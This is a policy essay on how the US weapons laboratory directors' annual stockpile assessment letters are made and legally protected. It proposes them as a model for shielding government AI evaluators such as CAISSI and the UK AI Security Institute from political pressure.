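# The nuclear laboratory directors' annual stockpile letters as a model for independent government AI evaluators

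## The annual letters, their authors and the government's AI evaluators

The director of each of the three US nuclear weapons laboratories, Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, signs a classified assessment letter every year. In it, the director assesses the safety, reliability and performance of each weapon type in the laboratory's care, and judges whether the United States must conduct an underground nuclear test to settle any doubt about the weapon. The Secretaries of Energy and Defense receive the letters and must pass them "without change" to the President, who sends them to Congress. The quoted wording comes from the statute, which the legal site PolicyRisk reproduces in *Annual Assessments and Reports to the President and Congress*.

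Few people ever read the letters, which the Secretaries and the President may forward only in classified form. *The state of the nuclear stockpile* (Mason, 2021), an account of the letters by the then director of Los Alamos, reports that several from the mid-1990s were unclassified and only a few pages long. Later directors added discussion of the supercomputers and experiments that had replaced test explosions, and then of the programs that refurbish ageing weapons. Mason writes that the purpose of the letters is to inform the President of the laboratory's confidence in the stockpile.

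That confidence used to rest largely on nuclear test explosions. In 1992 the United States stopped testing nuclear weapons underground, and a year later the Department of Energy set up the Stockpile Stewardship Program to learn through inspections, simulations and laboratory experiments whether the weapons would still work. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, traced what followed in *Nuclear Weapons* (2007). President Clinton ordered the yearly report in 1995, when he announced his support for a treaty banning all nuclear tests. He attached the condition that he would be prepared, in consultation with Congress, to withdraw from the treaty if the two Secretaries told him that a test was critical to confidence in a weapon. The Senate rejected the treaty in 1999, but the moratorium on testing remained national policy. President Bush kept the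 yearly report in 2001, and Congress wrote it into law in the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2003.

The letters have outlasted the treaty that prompted them, and they still bear on current policy. In a 2026 report, GAO described the moratorium as resting on a continuing assessment that the country does not need explosive tests to keep its weapons safe and effective. A director who wrote that a test was necessary would contradict the stated reason for not testing. But agency and congressional officials told GAO that the Secretaries, the President and Congress would hear of such a problem immediately, outside the annual process. The letter gives a named person a regular occasion to commit to a judgment, which is undramatic in most years.

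### The laboratories and the officials around them

Either Los Alamos or Lawrence Livermore designs each weapon's nuclear explosive package, the part that produces the nuclear yield. Sandia engineers most of the other components, including those that arm and fire the weapon, and integrates them with the package. Two laboratories are therefore responsible for each weapon. In a list GAO published in 2007, Los Alamos and Sandia were responsible for the W76, a warhead for submarine-launched missiles, and Livermore and Sandia were responsible for the W87, a warhead for land-based missiles.

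With two design laboratories, each can check the other. Before signing, a director must hear from a red team, a group of experts, some from the other two laboratories, who are assigned to challenge the assessment. Sandia's director, who signed her first letter in 2025, told Sandia Lab News (2025) that three independent teams make their own assessments and raise questions, "to make sure we have not missed something".

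The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) oversees and funds all three laboratories. It is a semi-autonomous part of the Department of Energy, created in 2000, that manages the country's warheads (Congressional Research Service, *The U.S. Nuclear Security Enterprise*, 2025). The directors are not in its chain of command the way ordinary officials are. A private company, Triad National Security, manages Los Alamos under contract to NNSA, so the director who assesses the weapons works for a contractor of the department that receives the assessment.

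Congress created the Nuclear Weapons Council in 1987 to coordinate the Departments of Energy and Defense on nuclear weapons. When GAO studied the Council, an under secretary of defense chaired it and the head of NNSA was a member. The Council receives the letters and assembles the package for the President, which contains an executive summary, a joint letter from the two Secretaries, and the directors' unaltered letters.

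A fourth assessment in that package comes from the commander of US Strategic Command (STRATCOM), which plans the use of the weapons and would carry it out. The commander covers the same ground as the directors and adds a judgment of military effectiveness, with advice from a panel of mostly retired laboratory, military and defense-industry experts. The President thus hears separately from the weapons' designers and the officer who has to rely on them.

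### Certifying a warhead and assessing it

Clinton's 1995 statement called the new duty a "reporting and certification requirement", and people outside the field still speak of the directors certifying the stockpile every year. Officials at NNSA and the laboratories told GAO that this is a mistake. They certify a warhead once. To do it, a laboratory director establishes that the design meets three sets of requirements:

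- its military characteristics, such as the yield it must produce;
- its stockpile-to-target sequence, which lists the normal and abnormal conditions that the weapon may meet between the storage bunker and the target;
- its interface requirements, meaning that it works with the missile or aircraft that carries it.

Once certified, a warhead stays certified until someone decertifies it or the military retires it. The annual assessment covers only whether the weapon type still meets the standards it met when it was certified. The Department of Energy defines reliability, for instance, as the probability that the weapon reaches its specified yield at the target, at any point in its lifetime and under any of the listed conditions, provided it receives the proper inputs.

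The distinction between certification and assessment matters for anyone who wants to borrow the arrangement. Certification is close to a yes or a no, and withdrawing it would be a grave step. An assessment allows for degrees, so a director can report that inspections have fallen behind, or that the tools for answering some question are weak, without withdrawing the certification. That makes it easier to be candid. It probably also makes it easier to soften the letter, since a superior who wanted a more comfortable one would only have to ask for milder wording.

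### What a government AI evaluator does

A government AI evaluator is a public body that tests AI models for capabilities that could do serious harm. It tries to find out how much a model helps with breaking into computer systems or making biological and chemical weapons, and whether the developer's safeguards can prevent misuse. In one kind of test, people with little expertise attempt a potentially harmful task with the model's help, and the evaluators measure how much the model improves their performance. Much of this testing happens before a model's public release, and it usually depends on voluntary agreements with the developer for access.

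The US government's AI evaluator has had three names. It began in November 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, inside the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) (Investing News Network, *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*). It became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in the autumn of 2026. By then the President had ordered federal agencies to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" (Tom's Hardware, *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'*, 2026).

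In its description of the *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence*, NIST gives the centre the task of reaching voluntary agreements with developers and leading unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, with cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as the main concerns. NIST also expects the centre to oppose "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments and to help secure American dominance of international standards. The same few people must therefore measure the dangers of an industry's products and promote the industry abroad. The weapons laboratories have a version of this problem, since their directors assess weapons that their own institutions designed and are paid to maintain.

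The British counterpart, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), was part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology until Prime Minister Andy Burnham dissolved the department in 2026 and moved the institute to the Cabinet Office, as Verdict reported in *The fall of DSIT*. UK AISI is much larger than CAISSI. It has reported funding of £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff, while CAISSI receives $10 million a year, according to an Associated Press report that ABC News carried as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). UK AISI also tests more widely. Its *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) lists autonomous behavior and influence on people alongside cyber, biology and chemistry.

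The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has written that its tests "are not 'government safety certificates'" and that it never endorses the safety of a particular model. In this respect, AI evaluators least resemble the weapons laboratories. A laboratory director compares a W76 with written requirements that the military settled long ago, and can draw on decades of data about that one design. An AI evaluator examines a product that its developer may replace within months, using methods that UK AISI calls a new science. The evaluator also has no certified baseline or standard to compare the model with, so it can report what the model did in a test but not that the model still meets a standard.

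*Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) is the closest an AI evaluator has come so far to an annual assessment letter. The two directors of UK AISI, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, sent it at the end of November 2026 to tell the Prime Minister about the growing risks. They wrote that "current safety techniques have significant limitations", as quoted in The Straits Times article *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. The letter was blunt, and as far as outsiders can tell, it reached Burnham intact. It became public because he asked the institute to publish it, as the Prime Minister's Office announced in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). But unlike an American President, who must forward the laboratory letters, Burnham had no such duty and could have kept the letter private if he disliked its message.

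### Five forms of political pressure

Political pressure on an evaluator means removing, silencing or bypassing it, editing its reports, or cutting its funding because of what it finds or may find. These five forms work differently, so a safeguard against one may not prevent another.

- *Removal*: someone with power over the evaluator dismisses the person or declines to renew the appointment. A minister who fires the head of a testing body the week after an unwelcome result is the plain case.
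- *Suppression*: the evaluator reaches a finding, and a superior keeps it from the people who are supposed to receive it. The report on a dangerous model exists, and it stays in the department.
- *Editing*: the finding arrives, but a superior has changed it on the way. A director writes that a nuclear test "is necessary" and the President reads that one "may be useful".
- *Defunding*: the evaluator keeps the job and the right to speak, and loses the money, staff or data behind the judgment. If NNSA stopped paying for the yearly disassembly and inspection of warheads, the directors would still have letters to sign and much less to put in them.
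- *Bypassing*: officials leave the evaluator alone and decide without the evaluator's advice, or take the question to someone more agreeable. A President could order a nuclear test without asking the directors whether the stockpile needed one.

The word "because" makes the definition hard to apply. Outsiders can usually see that an official has gone or that a budget has shrunk, but the motive is harder to establish. Officials fired a new director of CAISI within days in April 2026, and by August members of Congress were asking why the centre had stopped publishing its reports. The account in ABC News gives no reason for either. These events look like removal and suppression, but whether they were political pressure depends on why they happened.

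Secrecy by itself is poor evidence of suppression. UK AISI withholds some results because they contain sensitive material, and the laboratory letters are secret by law. A finding is suppressed when it is kept from its intended readers, who for the weapons letters are the President and Congress. Similarly, a small budget counts as defunding only if someone cut it or held it down because of the findings. Bad news can also lead to more funding. In October 2026, amid alarm about AI-enabled attacks, the British government promised UK AISI another £120 million, as The Straits Times reported in *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

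In October 2026 the administration was planning to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, according to a report by The Information that CNA relayed in *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. A White House official attributed the plan to trouble coordinating with the Commerce Department. Critics feared that the centre's findings "could be altered or muted", as ABC News put it, while others thought that being closer to the President might bring the centre prominence and perhaps money. Both could be right, because evaluators in the White House would be harder to bypass but also easier to pressure.

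The letter arrangement guards against some of the five forms better than others. It includes a rule that letters be forwarded unaltered, a legal protection for directors who give their own views (which Congress first enacted in 1997), challenge by experts from the other laboratories, and a fixed annual date. The rule of unaltered transmission is plainly aimed at editing, and the fixed date makes it awkward to suppress a letter, because Congress knows when to expect one. The duty to forward a letter does not oblige a President to heed it. It is less clear whether the arrangement prevents removal or defunding, and an official who is blocked from using one form may try another.

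## What the law requires and whom it protects

### The bargain of August 1995

The laboratory directors' yearly duty began as part of a bargain over a nuclear test ban treaty. In August 1995 President Clinton decided to seek a ban on every nuclear explosion, however small, but he had to convince military leaders and senators that American weapons would stay reliable without tests. Clinton (1995), in *Statement on Comprehensive Nuclear Weapons Test Ban Negotiations*, cited an assurance from the Secretary of Energy and the directors that the Stockpile Stewardship Program could maintain the deterrent under the ban. He tied the program to the new yearly procedure and made American membership in the treaty subject to conditions known as safeguards.

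Safeguards dated back to at least 1963, when the Joint Chiefs of Staff set four conditions for supporting the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which banned all nuclear tests except those underground. The conditions included a vigorous underground testing program and modern weapons laboratories. President Kennedy's written assurances helped the treaty win Senate approval, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty*, a 2009 history of the safeguards.

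*Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty Safeguards*, published by the State Department's International Information Programs, lists Clinton's six safeguards. Under the first five, the United States would run the stewardship program, maintain its laboratories, keep the basic ability to resume testing, and improve its monitoring of the treaty and its intelligence on foreign weapons programs. Under the sixth, Safeguard F, Clinton would be prepared to withdraw from the treaty under its "supreme national interests" clause if the Secretaries of Defense and Energy could no longer certify high confidence in a weapon type they considered critical to the deterrent. The Secretaries would take advice from the Nuclear Weapons Council, the laboratory directors and the STRATCOM commander before reporting.

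The directors' assurance helped Clinton sign the treaty, and any later doubts they had could help a President withdraw from it. The laboratories they ran also depended on the stockpile stewardship program they vouched for, and benefited from it. Congress appropriated $68.9 billion for the program from fiscal year 1996 through 2008, by the Congressional Research Service's count, and the laboratories' share in fiscal year 2008 was about $3.3 billion.

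But under Safeguard F the directors were only advisers. The Secretaries decided which weapons were critical and what to tell the President, and they had no duty to show him what the directors had written. The Energy Department's announcement of the second yearly certification, *Nuclear stockpile certified safe, reliable*, attributes it to the two Secretaries. A Secretary who badly wanted the treaty could have summarized a worried director's advice in a way that made the director sound confident.

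### From a President's promise to a statute

Safeguard F was also only a presidential commitment. When the Senate debated the treaty in 1999, Senator Joseph Biden pointed out that the safeguards were "merely statements of policy by the President" and could not bind Clinton's successors. He presented an amendment that would have bound them by requiring the Secretaries to certify the stockpile in writing each year and attach the views of the directors and the other advisers, along with any minority views. The Senate accepted the amendment by unanimous consent but then rejected the treaty by 51 votes to 48, so the amendment never took effect.

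In December 2002, Congress used section 3141 of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2003 to make the yearly report a legal duty, independent of any plans for a treaty. The Secretaries still give the President their own conclusions, but they must now send the directors' reports too, unaltered. The senators' 1999 text had taken a similar approach, but it also mentioned minority views. The statute has no exact equivalent, and its closest provision requires each director to summarize what the red teams found.

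Congress has amended the law several times since, according to the notes in the 2018 U.S. Code, as reproduced by Justia. In 2009 it allowed NNSA to set up dual validation teams, in which experts from the rival design laboratory run their own calculations and experiments on a warhead. In December 2013 it moved the Secretaries' deadline from March 1 to February 1 and added a fallback for years when the President forwards nothing. The 2013 changes suggest that members had trouble getting the package on time.

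Congress last changed the law in December 2025, when it repealed 50 U.S.C. 2525 and reenacted it as 10 U.S.C. 6117, in the part of the federal code that governs the armed forces. The duties stayed the same, so the move mainly matters to readers who follow a citation in an older document to the repealed section.

### The letter's path to Congress

The present text, as PolicyRisk reproduces it, sets four dates.

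- By December 1, each director sends the report to the Secretary of Energy and to the Nuclear Weapons Council. The STRATCOM commander reports to the Secretary of Defense and the Council.
- By February 1, the two Secretaries send all the reports to the President "without change". They may add comments on any of them, and they give their own conclusions about the stockpile.
- By March 15, the President forwards everything to Congress, with comments if he wishes to make any.
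- If the President misses that date, the directors and the commander must brief the congressional defense committees by March 30 on what they reported.

A director does not have to wait for the deadline. Sandia's director signed her 2025 letter on September 22, as Sandia Lab News reported, ten weeks before it was due.

The letters must be passed on unaltered, so a superior can disagree with a director but cannot change what the director wrote. An Energy Secretary who finds a letter too gloomy may say so at any length in a separate document, and the President and Congress can read both. This modest rule is probably the best part of the statute. It prevents the Secretaries from hiding a disagreement but does not otherwise limit them.

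The rule protects the report only after the director submits it, so it does not stop an official from asking for a milder sentence the week before. The words "without change" also apply only to the Secretaries' step. The President must forward "the matters received", which has much the same effect if what he received was complete. But if a Secretary had secretly altered a letter, the President could forward the altered version on time without triggering the fallback briefing. The Secretary would be taking a considerable risk, because the Council would have its own copy, and the director would know the original wording and could tell Congress.

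If the package has not reached Congress by March 15, the directors must give the fallback briefing, whether a Secretary or the President is holding the package up. They do not need anyone's permission. The statute says they "shall" give the briefing, and this duty protects them better than a right would, because a director who chose to go to Congress over the President's head would look disloyal. However, the committees are guaranteed only a briefing about the report, not the report itself, and the statute sets no penalty for a President who never sends it.

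None of this helps the public, because the letters are sent only in classified form. Someone outside government can learn that a director has signed a letter, and sometimes hears an official's summary of the package, but cannot check the summary. If a President misdescribed the letters in a speech, only people with clearances could contradict the description, and most of them could not quote the text. The statute protects the letter's delivery to a small set of readers but does not help a director who wants to publish it.

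### What a director must answer

The statute also prescribes the letter's contents, most importantly an answer on whether an underground test is necessary. An author who answers yes must identify the specific tests and explain why nothing short of a test would be enough. The author must then list any tests that are not necessary but "might have value", explain what that value would be, and judge how ready the country is to conduct the tests in both groups.

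Because directors are asked the question every year, they cannot avoid it by staying silent, and they do not have to decide when to raise nuclear testing with the President. The middle category also helps, because without it a director who thought a test would be informative but unnecessary would have to either alarm the President or omit that view.

A director who says that a test is necessary must defend that claim against the alternatives, but one who says that no test is necessary does not have to explain why. That seems reasonable for a country with a moratorium, where the exceptional answer should need justification. But it also makes "no" the easier answer to write, which readers in Congress should probably keep in mind.

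Directors must also report what their judgment is based on. They state whether the scientific tools behind the assessment are adequate and whether the manufacturing facilities have what they need to find and fix defects. They summarize and discuss the red teams' findings, give the results of any dual validation, and list the past year's significant finding investigations, which are formal inquiries into possible defects. Congress added the list of investigations in 2013. This requirement makes it harder for directors to justify omitting an awkward inquiry by saying it is unfinished.

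The last item on the list is the broadest. Each author must identify and discuss "any matter having an adverse effect" on the ability to judge the weapons accurately. If NNSA cut the number of warheads that technicians take apart each year, or if a laboratory lost the people who understood an old design, the director would have to report it here. The wording is not limited to technical matters, so it arguably also covers an official who withheld data or pressured the analysts, although a director might need courage to report a superior.

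### The individual-views clause

In November 1997, five years before it wrote the annual report into law, Congress barred any "representative of the President" from acting against a laboratory director, or otherwise constraining one, "for presenting individual views" to the President, the National Security Council or Congress about the safety, security, effectiveness and reliability of the stockpile. The clause also protected the heads of the weapons production plants, members of the Nuclear Weapons Council and the STRATCOM commander. Its original wording survives in the history notes to the U.S. Code's *Advice to President and Congress regarding safety, security, and reliability*. Clinton had signed the test ban treaty in 1996, and the obvious danger was that an administration committed to it would not want to hear that a weapon needed testing.

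Congress rewrote the clause in the defense act of January 2, 2013, and the substance of that version is still in force. The current text, at 10 U.S.C. 6126, begins "No individual, including a representative of the President", which is much wider than the 1997 wording. The directors work for private contractors, and a manager at one of those companies could dismiss a director without being a representative in the sense of the 1997 law. The protected subjects now also include the credibility of the nuclear forces, and the condition of and plans for the buildings, equipment and skills that support the stockpile.

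A change of preposition may have weakened the directors' protection. The 1997 clause forbade action against a director "for presenting" views, which plainly covers punishment afterward. Under the wording in force since 2013, nobody may act against or constrain a director "from presenting" them. Taken literally, that refers to stopping a director from speaking. It would be odd to read it as allowing reprisals, since a director who expects to lose the job for speaking is under a fairly strong constraint, but the 1997 wording covered reprisals more clearly.

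Two other edits narrowed the protection. The views must now be "professional" instead of "individual", so a director's general opinions on nuclear policy may not be covered. In 2019 Congress also removed the STRATCOM commander from the clause. The commander has to write a yearly report, as the directors do, but is now protected only while sitting on the Nuclear Weapons Council.

The clause has gaps that matter in a serious dispute. It sets no penalty and provides no office or court where a director can complain. Its definition of a representative of the President covers Senate-confirmed officials of the two departments, the National Security Council, the Joint Chiefs and the White House budget office, but does not mention the President, and it is unclear whether "no individual" includes the President. The protected audiences do not include the Secretary of Energy or the press. The annual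 letter is presumably protected because it goes to the President and Congress, even though a Secretary receives it first, but blunt private advice meant only for the Secretary may not be.

In the same section, Congress declared that advice on the stockpile should be "scientifically based, without regard for politics". Congress labeled this declaration a "sense of Congress", which is a nonbinding opinion.

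### Reports between the annual letters

A serious defect could appear in January, eleven months before the next letters are due. Officials told GAO that the country's leaders would hear of such a problem immediately, and the law partly supports that expectation.

The older of the two channels dates from the defense act for fiscal year 1997. The head of a laboratory or production plant must report to the Administrator of NNSA, as soon as practicable, any difficulty there that has a significant bearing on confidence in a weapon's safety or reliability. The Administrator then has 10 days to send the report, with comments, to the defense committees, both Secretaries and the President. The current version is the U.S. Code section *Reports on critical difficulties at national security laboratories*. This channel is fast, and it includes the heads of the production plants, who write no annual letter.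 Its weak point is that every report must pass through the Administrator, who oversees and funds the institution reporting the trouble. The section does not require the Administrator to forward reports "without change" and provides no fallback briefing. A report held up there should still come out later, because the law also requires its inclusion in the annual package.

Congress added the second channel in December 2024, and it is now in the U.S. Code as *Notification of Certain Regulations That Impact the National Nuclear Security Administration*. If a director concludes that a federal regulation could inhibit NNSA from keeping the stockpile safe, secure or effective without explosive testing, the director has 15 days to notify Congress. Unlike the first channel, this one runs straight from the director to Congress, without passing through a Secretary, the Administrator or the President.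 The notice must be unclassified, though it may have a classified annex, so Congress could publish the notice itself the same day.

This is the directors' most direct line to Congress, and it is reserved for complaints about regulation, a subject in which their laboratories have an interest of their own. A rule that slows work with plutonium might well threaten stewardship, or it might just be expensive for the laboratory, and the director decides which. Members understandably wanted to hear about regulations promptly, but it is harder to see why the more serious finding, that a warhead no longer works, should still have to go through the Administrator and in the yearly classified package.

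### Which pressure each provision works against

Set against the five forms of political pressure, the provisions cluster around editing and suppression.

| Provision | Form of pressure | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered transmission | Editing | Requests for milder wording before the director signs |
| Fixed dates and fallback briefing | Suppression | A briefing in place of the letter itself |
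| Yearly answer on testing | Suppression | A cautious "might have value" where the director means "necessary" |
| Duty to name impairments | Defunding, by exposing it | The cut itself |
| Individual-views clause | Removal and suppression | Dismissal on some other stated ground |
| Critical-difficulty reports | Suppression between letters | Delay or editing by the NNSA Administrator |
| 15-day notice on regulations | Suppression and editing | Every subject except regulation |

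The protection against removal is weaker than it appears. Dismissing a director over an unwelcome letter would be unlawful, but a sensible official or company would instead cite a security lapse or a budget overrun, and one can usually be found at a large weapons laboratory. The director would then have to prove the real motive, with no set procedure for doing so. The clause may work better as a deterrent, since members of Congress would ask questions about a dismissal soon after an unwelcome letter.

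The law offers little protection against defunding beyond disclosure. A director can tell Congress that money for inspections has run short, and must do so in the letter if the shortage impairs the assessment. But under an exception in the individual-views clause, the protection for views on capabilities and infrastructure does not affect "the interagency budget process", in which the departments and the White House negotiate what to request. The budget office may therefore cut a program that a director has just defended. Congress will hear about the damage and can restore the money.

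The table omits bypassing because no provision prevents it. The President must receive the directors' answer on testing every year, but nothing obliges him to wait for it, agree with it or mention it when he decides. The law can at most ensure that a President who goes against the directors' advice has received it, and that some members of Congress know it.

### James Doyle and the staff below the directors

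These protections cover only a handful of senior people, but the directors' letters depend on what thousands of other laboratory employees are willing to tell the directors. The case of James Doyle, a political scientist who had worked at Los Alamos for 17 years, shows how little of the law applies to staff one or two levels down. The fullest account of his case is the Center for Public Integrity's *Nuclear weapons lab employee fired after publishing scathing critique* (2014).

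Doyle wrote "Why Eliminate Nuclear Weapons?" in his spare time. The article called nuclear deterrence a myth and argued for abolition, a goal President Obama had endorsed. The rules did not require Doyle to submit it to the laboratory's classification reviewers, but he did, and they cleared it. The journal *Survival* published it online on February 1, 2013, with a note that the views were his own. The wider individual-views clause had become law a month earlier.

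Five days later Doyle's managers asked for copies of all his publications. He eventually learned that someone at the House Armed Services Committee wanted to see them. On February 7 three trained reviewers told the laboratory's chief classification officer that they found nothing secret in the article, but he overruled them and declared it classified. Security staff then wanted to erase the drafts from Doyle's home computer. He refused at first, but said he gave in after officials told him he would lose a day's pay for each day he held out. The laboratory suspended his clearance for a month, stopped his work travel, and later withdrew his access to intelligence on foreign nuclear programs. On July 8, 2014, the day after the Center asked NNSA about his case, the laboratory dismissed him and told him he was part of a round of layoffs.

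The motive for Doyle's dismissal remains unproven. He believed that the laboratory was punishing him for the article, and the timing gives him some support. So does the fact that Los Alamos and its allies on the committee were then seeking funds for a $6.5 billion plutonium factory. But Doyle's superior at the time, Scott Gibbs, said that the complaints he heard were about classified information, not Doyle's opinions, and that officials had long disagreed over whether the material was secret. Classification officials at the Energy and State Departments upheld the decision. An internal review criticized the laboratory's unclear rules and found that Doyle had acted in good faith. It also found "no evidence of infringement of intellectual freedom", but did not explain how it had reached that conclusion.

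The individual-views clause would not have helped Doyle, whatever the motive was. He was not a director, he had written for the public instead of the President or Congress, and his subject was the wisdom of having nuclear weapons, not the condition of the stockpile. *Los Alamos, Freedom of Speech, and Nuclear Disaster* (Gronlund, 2014) defended him on the broader ground that government employees may state their own opinions if they make clear that they do not speak for their employer. That free-speech argument does not depend on the stockpile law. Because Doyle was not disputing a stockpile assessment, his case is an imperfect test of what would happen to a weapons scientist who did.

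The ruling on Doyle's whistleblower complaint does carry over. NNSA dismissed the complaint, and in June 2014 the Energy Department's appeals office upheld the dismissal. The office ruled that to qualify for protection, he would have had to disclose a "substantial violation" of a law, rule or regulation, and that a "debatable assertion" that an official had misapplied classification guidance was not enough. Most technical dissent consists of debatable assertions. An engineer who told a congressional committee that a director's letter overstated a warhead's reliability might well be denied protection too, since an overconfident letter breaks no law.

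## How one year's assessment is made

Los Alamos National Laboratory says that more than 1,000 people contribute to its annual assessment letter over almost 14 months, and that the letter draws on a classified assessment of about 100 pages. The best public account of how all three laboratories do this work is still the 2007 GAO study. GAO's auditors read the main reports from the 2005 and 2006 cycles and interviewed people who wrote and received them.

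### The 2005 cycle

Technical staff at the laboratories began the analysis for the 2005 cycle in December 2004 and finished in July 2005. The three directors and the STRATCOM commander completed their reports by the middle of October, well before the legal deadline. The Nuclear Weapons Council worked on its executive summary from the end of September until the end of February 2006. The whole cycle took about 14 months, so each annual cycle begins before the previous one ends.

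It produced seven kinds of report.

| Report | Author | Main reader |
|---|---|---|
| Technical report on each weapon type | Staff of the responsible design laboratory and Sandia | The directors, NNSA and the military |
| Red team report | The red team at each laboratory | That laboratory's director |
| Director's report (the annual assessment letter) | Each laboratory director | The Secretaries and the Council |
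| Advisory group report | STRATCOM's panel of outside experts | The STRATCOM commander |
| Commander's report | The STRATCOM commander | The Secretaries and the Council |
| Project officers' report on each weapon type | A joint Energy and Defense group for that weapon | The Council |
| Report on Stockpile Assessments | The Council | The President, then Congress |

The technical reports, officially called annual assessment reports, contain most of the detail. Each covers one weapon type, compares it with its military requirements, and addresses whether it might need an underground test. Dozens of scientists and engineers at each laboratory wrote or reviewed the 2005 reports, which went through three to five drafts.

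*The Annual Assessment Reporting Process* (Shalles, 2020) describes the slightly earlier calendar that Los Alamos followed by 2020. NNSA sends its instructions in January, and the director appoints the red team in February. Laboratory managers read a first draft of each technical report in March. A second draft goes to NNSA, the other two laboratories and the military project officers in late April. The laboratory issues the final reports in late July, and the director hears from the red team and outside reviewers in August. The letter is ready to send by the end of September.

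Shalles adds that nobody runs calculations or experiments just for the technical reports. The reports summarize what the Stockpile Stewardship Program has already learned about each weapon, so cutting that research would weaken them too.

### Taking weapons apart

Some of the evidence comes from weapons that the stewardship program selects at random from the active stockpile each year. Workers take them apart, inspect the pieces and test them. Some tests are done in a laboratory, and others fly a mock weapon under realistic conditions. Sandia does most of its nonnuclear testing beside the Pantex weapons plant in Texas and at the Tonopah Test Range in Nevada, according to Sandia Lab News' *Labs director signs annual stockpile assessment letter* (2023).

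When an inspection finds something that may affect a weapon, the laboratory can open a significant finding investigation. The problem may be a manufacturing flaw, a design that does not work as intended, or a change caused by aging. Weapons age because of radiation from their own materials, chemical reactions, vibration during transport and changes in temperature. Investigators look for the cause, estimate how the problem affects safety, reliability and performance, and recommend a repair if the weapon needs one.

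Random selection lets the laboratories draw conclusions about weapons that nobody has opened, but only if workers open a large enough sample. Suppose, with invented figures, that one weapon in twenty has a certain defect. If workers open ten weapons in a year, they have about a 60 percent chance of missing the defect. If delays cut the number to five, the chance rises to about 77 percent.

When GAO studied the process, NNSA officials told the auditors that limited production capacity, particularly at Pantex, had contributed to a backlog of inspections and affected the laboratories' ability to make a complete assessment. The laboratories described the backlog in their technical reports. They also told GAO they were still confident that they understood how the plants had made the weapons, since the existing types had been in the stockpile for decades.

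### Simulations and old test data

Inspection cannot show whether the nuclear explosive package would still work. In most modern warheads, the nuclear explosion of a first stage, the primary, drives a second stage, the secondary, which brings the weapon to its militarily useful yield. Parts of this process occur only in a nuclear explosion, so designers simulate them on supercomputers. They support these simulations with laboratory experiments and check the results against records from the roughly 1,000 nuclear tests the United States conducted before the 1992 moratorium.

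Los Alamos keeps its test records in a classified library with tens of millions of items, including drawings of the devices and the measurements from each test. Many of the items exist nowhere else. The laboratory's assessment coordinator, Kevin Smale, calls the library the starting point for every year's work.

The old tests are an imperfect check on the simulations because they mostly measured broad results such as yield. GAO noted in an earlier report, from February 2006, that only a few collected data on the uncertainties in a particular part of the explosive package. A simulation might therefore match the yield of an old test even though it contains two errors that cancel out. The same errors might not cancel in a warhead whose materials have aged another thirty years.

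### Margins and uncertainties

In 2001 Los Alamos and Livermore began developing a common method, called quantification of margins and uncertainties (QMU), for expressing their confidence in a weapon. Experts list the factors most critical to a successful explosion. For each factor they estimate the value they expect and the value at which the weapon would fail. The difference between the two values is the margin. The uncertainty is how far off those estimates might be. Dividing the margin by the uncertainty gives a confidence ratio.

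In an invented example, designers expect some quantity in the explosion to reach 100 units, and the weapon fails if it falls below 80, so the margin is 20. They think the true value could be as much as 6 units lower than expected, and the true failure point as much as 4 units higher. The total uncertainty is therefore 10, and the ratio of margin to uncertainty is 2. Even if both estimates are wrong by the full amount, the weapon reaches 94 when it needs 84.

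Now suppose that ageing lowers the expected value to 92. The margin shrinks to 12 and the ratio to 1.2. In the worst case the weapon reaches 86 and needs 84, so it still works, but barely. The laboratory can replace the ageing part to restore the margin, or it can study the problem further. If better experiments cut the uncertainty to 5, the ratio rises to 2.4 without any change to the weapon.

The ratio is most useful for tracking a weapon over time, according to the National Academies' *Use of the QMU Methodology*, part of an expert review of the method. For example, designers can monitor the ratio as the gas in a weapon's gas bottle ages and replace the bottle before the margin gets too small.

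It is harder to say how high the ratio should be. In the 2003 paper that introduced the method, the weapons chiefs at the two laboratories wrote that the margin must "significantly" exceed the uncertainty, but they did not define the word. A ratio just above 1 is not very reassuring, because the laboratories may have underestimated the uncertainty. The National Academies' reviewers also found that the laboratories had no agreed definition of uncertainty, so some figures might represent one standard deviation, a common measure of spread, and others two.

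The definition makes a large difference. In the aged example, if the errors follow a bell curve and the uncertainty of 10 is one standard deviation, the weapon has about a 12 percent chance of failing. If 10 is two standard deviations, the chance is below 1 percent. The ratio is 1.2 in both cases, so someone who read only the ratio could not tell them apart.

Much of the uncertainty comes from the simulations. The National Academies' reviewers reported that the computer codes left out some physical processes and represented others only crudely. Users adjusted the settings, within reasonable values, to best fit a chosen set of data, so a good match is weaker evidence of accuracy. The reviewers saw no clear way to estimate how accurate a simulation would be for an experiment that nobody had yet done, except by relying heavily on expert judgment. This problem applies to ageing warheads, because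 nobody is allowed to explode one.

Experts also use their judgment to choose which factors go on the list, and the two laboratories made their lists differently. Livermore looked for ways a weapon might fail, while Los Alamos divided the explosion into stages and asked what the weapon had to achieve at each one. Livermore was willing to calculate a single ratio for an important factor in the W80, a cruise missile warhead. Los Alamos preferred not to for the W76, partly because it feared the Defense Department would think the method more formal than it was. That worry was sensible, since a ratio looks more objective than the choices behind it. Those choices are also one reason outside scientists have been able to dispute the laboratories' conclusions.

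In the 2007 assessment, the laboratories applied the method to only one performance measure for each warhead, according to the National Academies' *QMU and the Annual Assessment Review*. They compared the primary's expected yield with the minimum needed to drive the secondary. A Sandia representative joked that his laboratory was "one percent QMU-ized". Even so, Los Alamos used the method to identify two design changes that should increase the small margin in the W88, a submarine missile warhead, and to close a significant finding investigation that had been open for nine years.

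### The reliability figure

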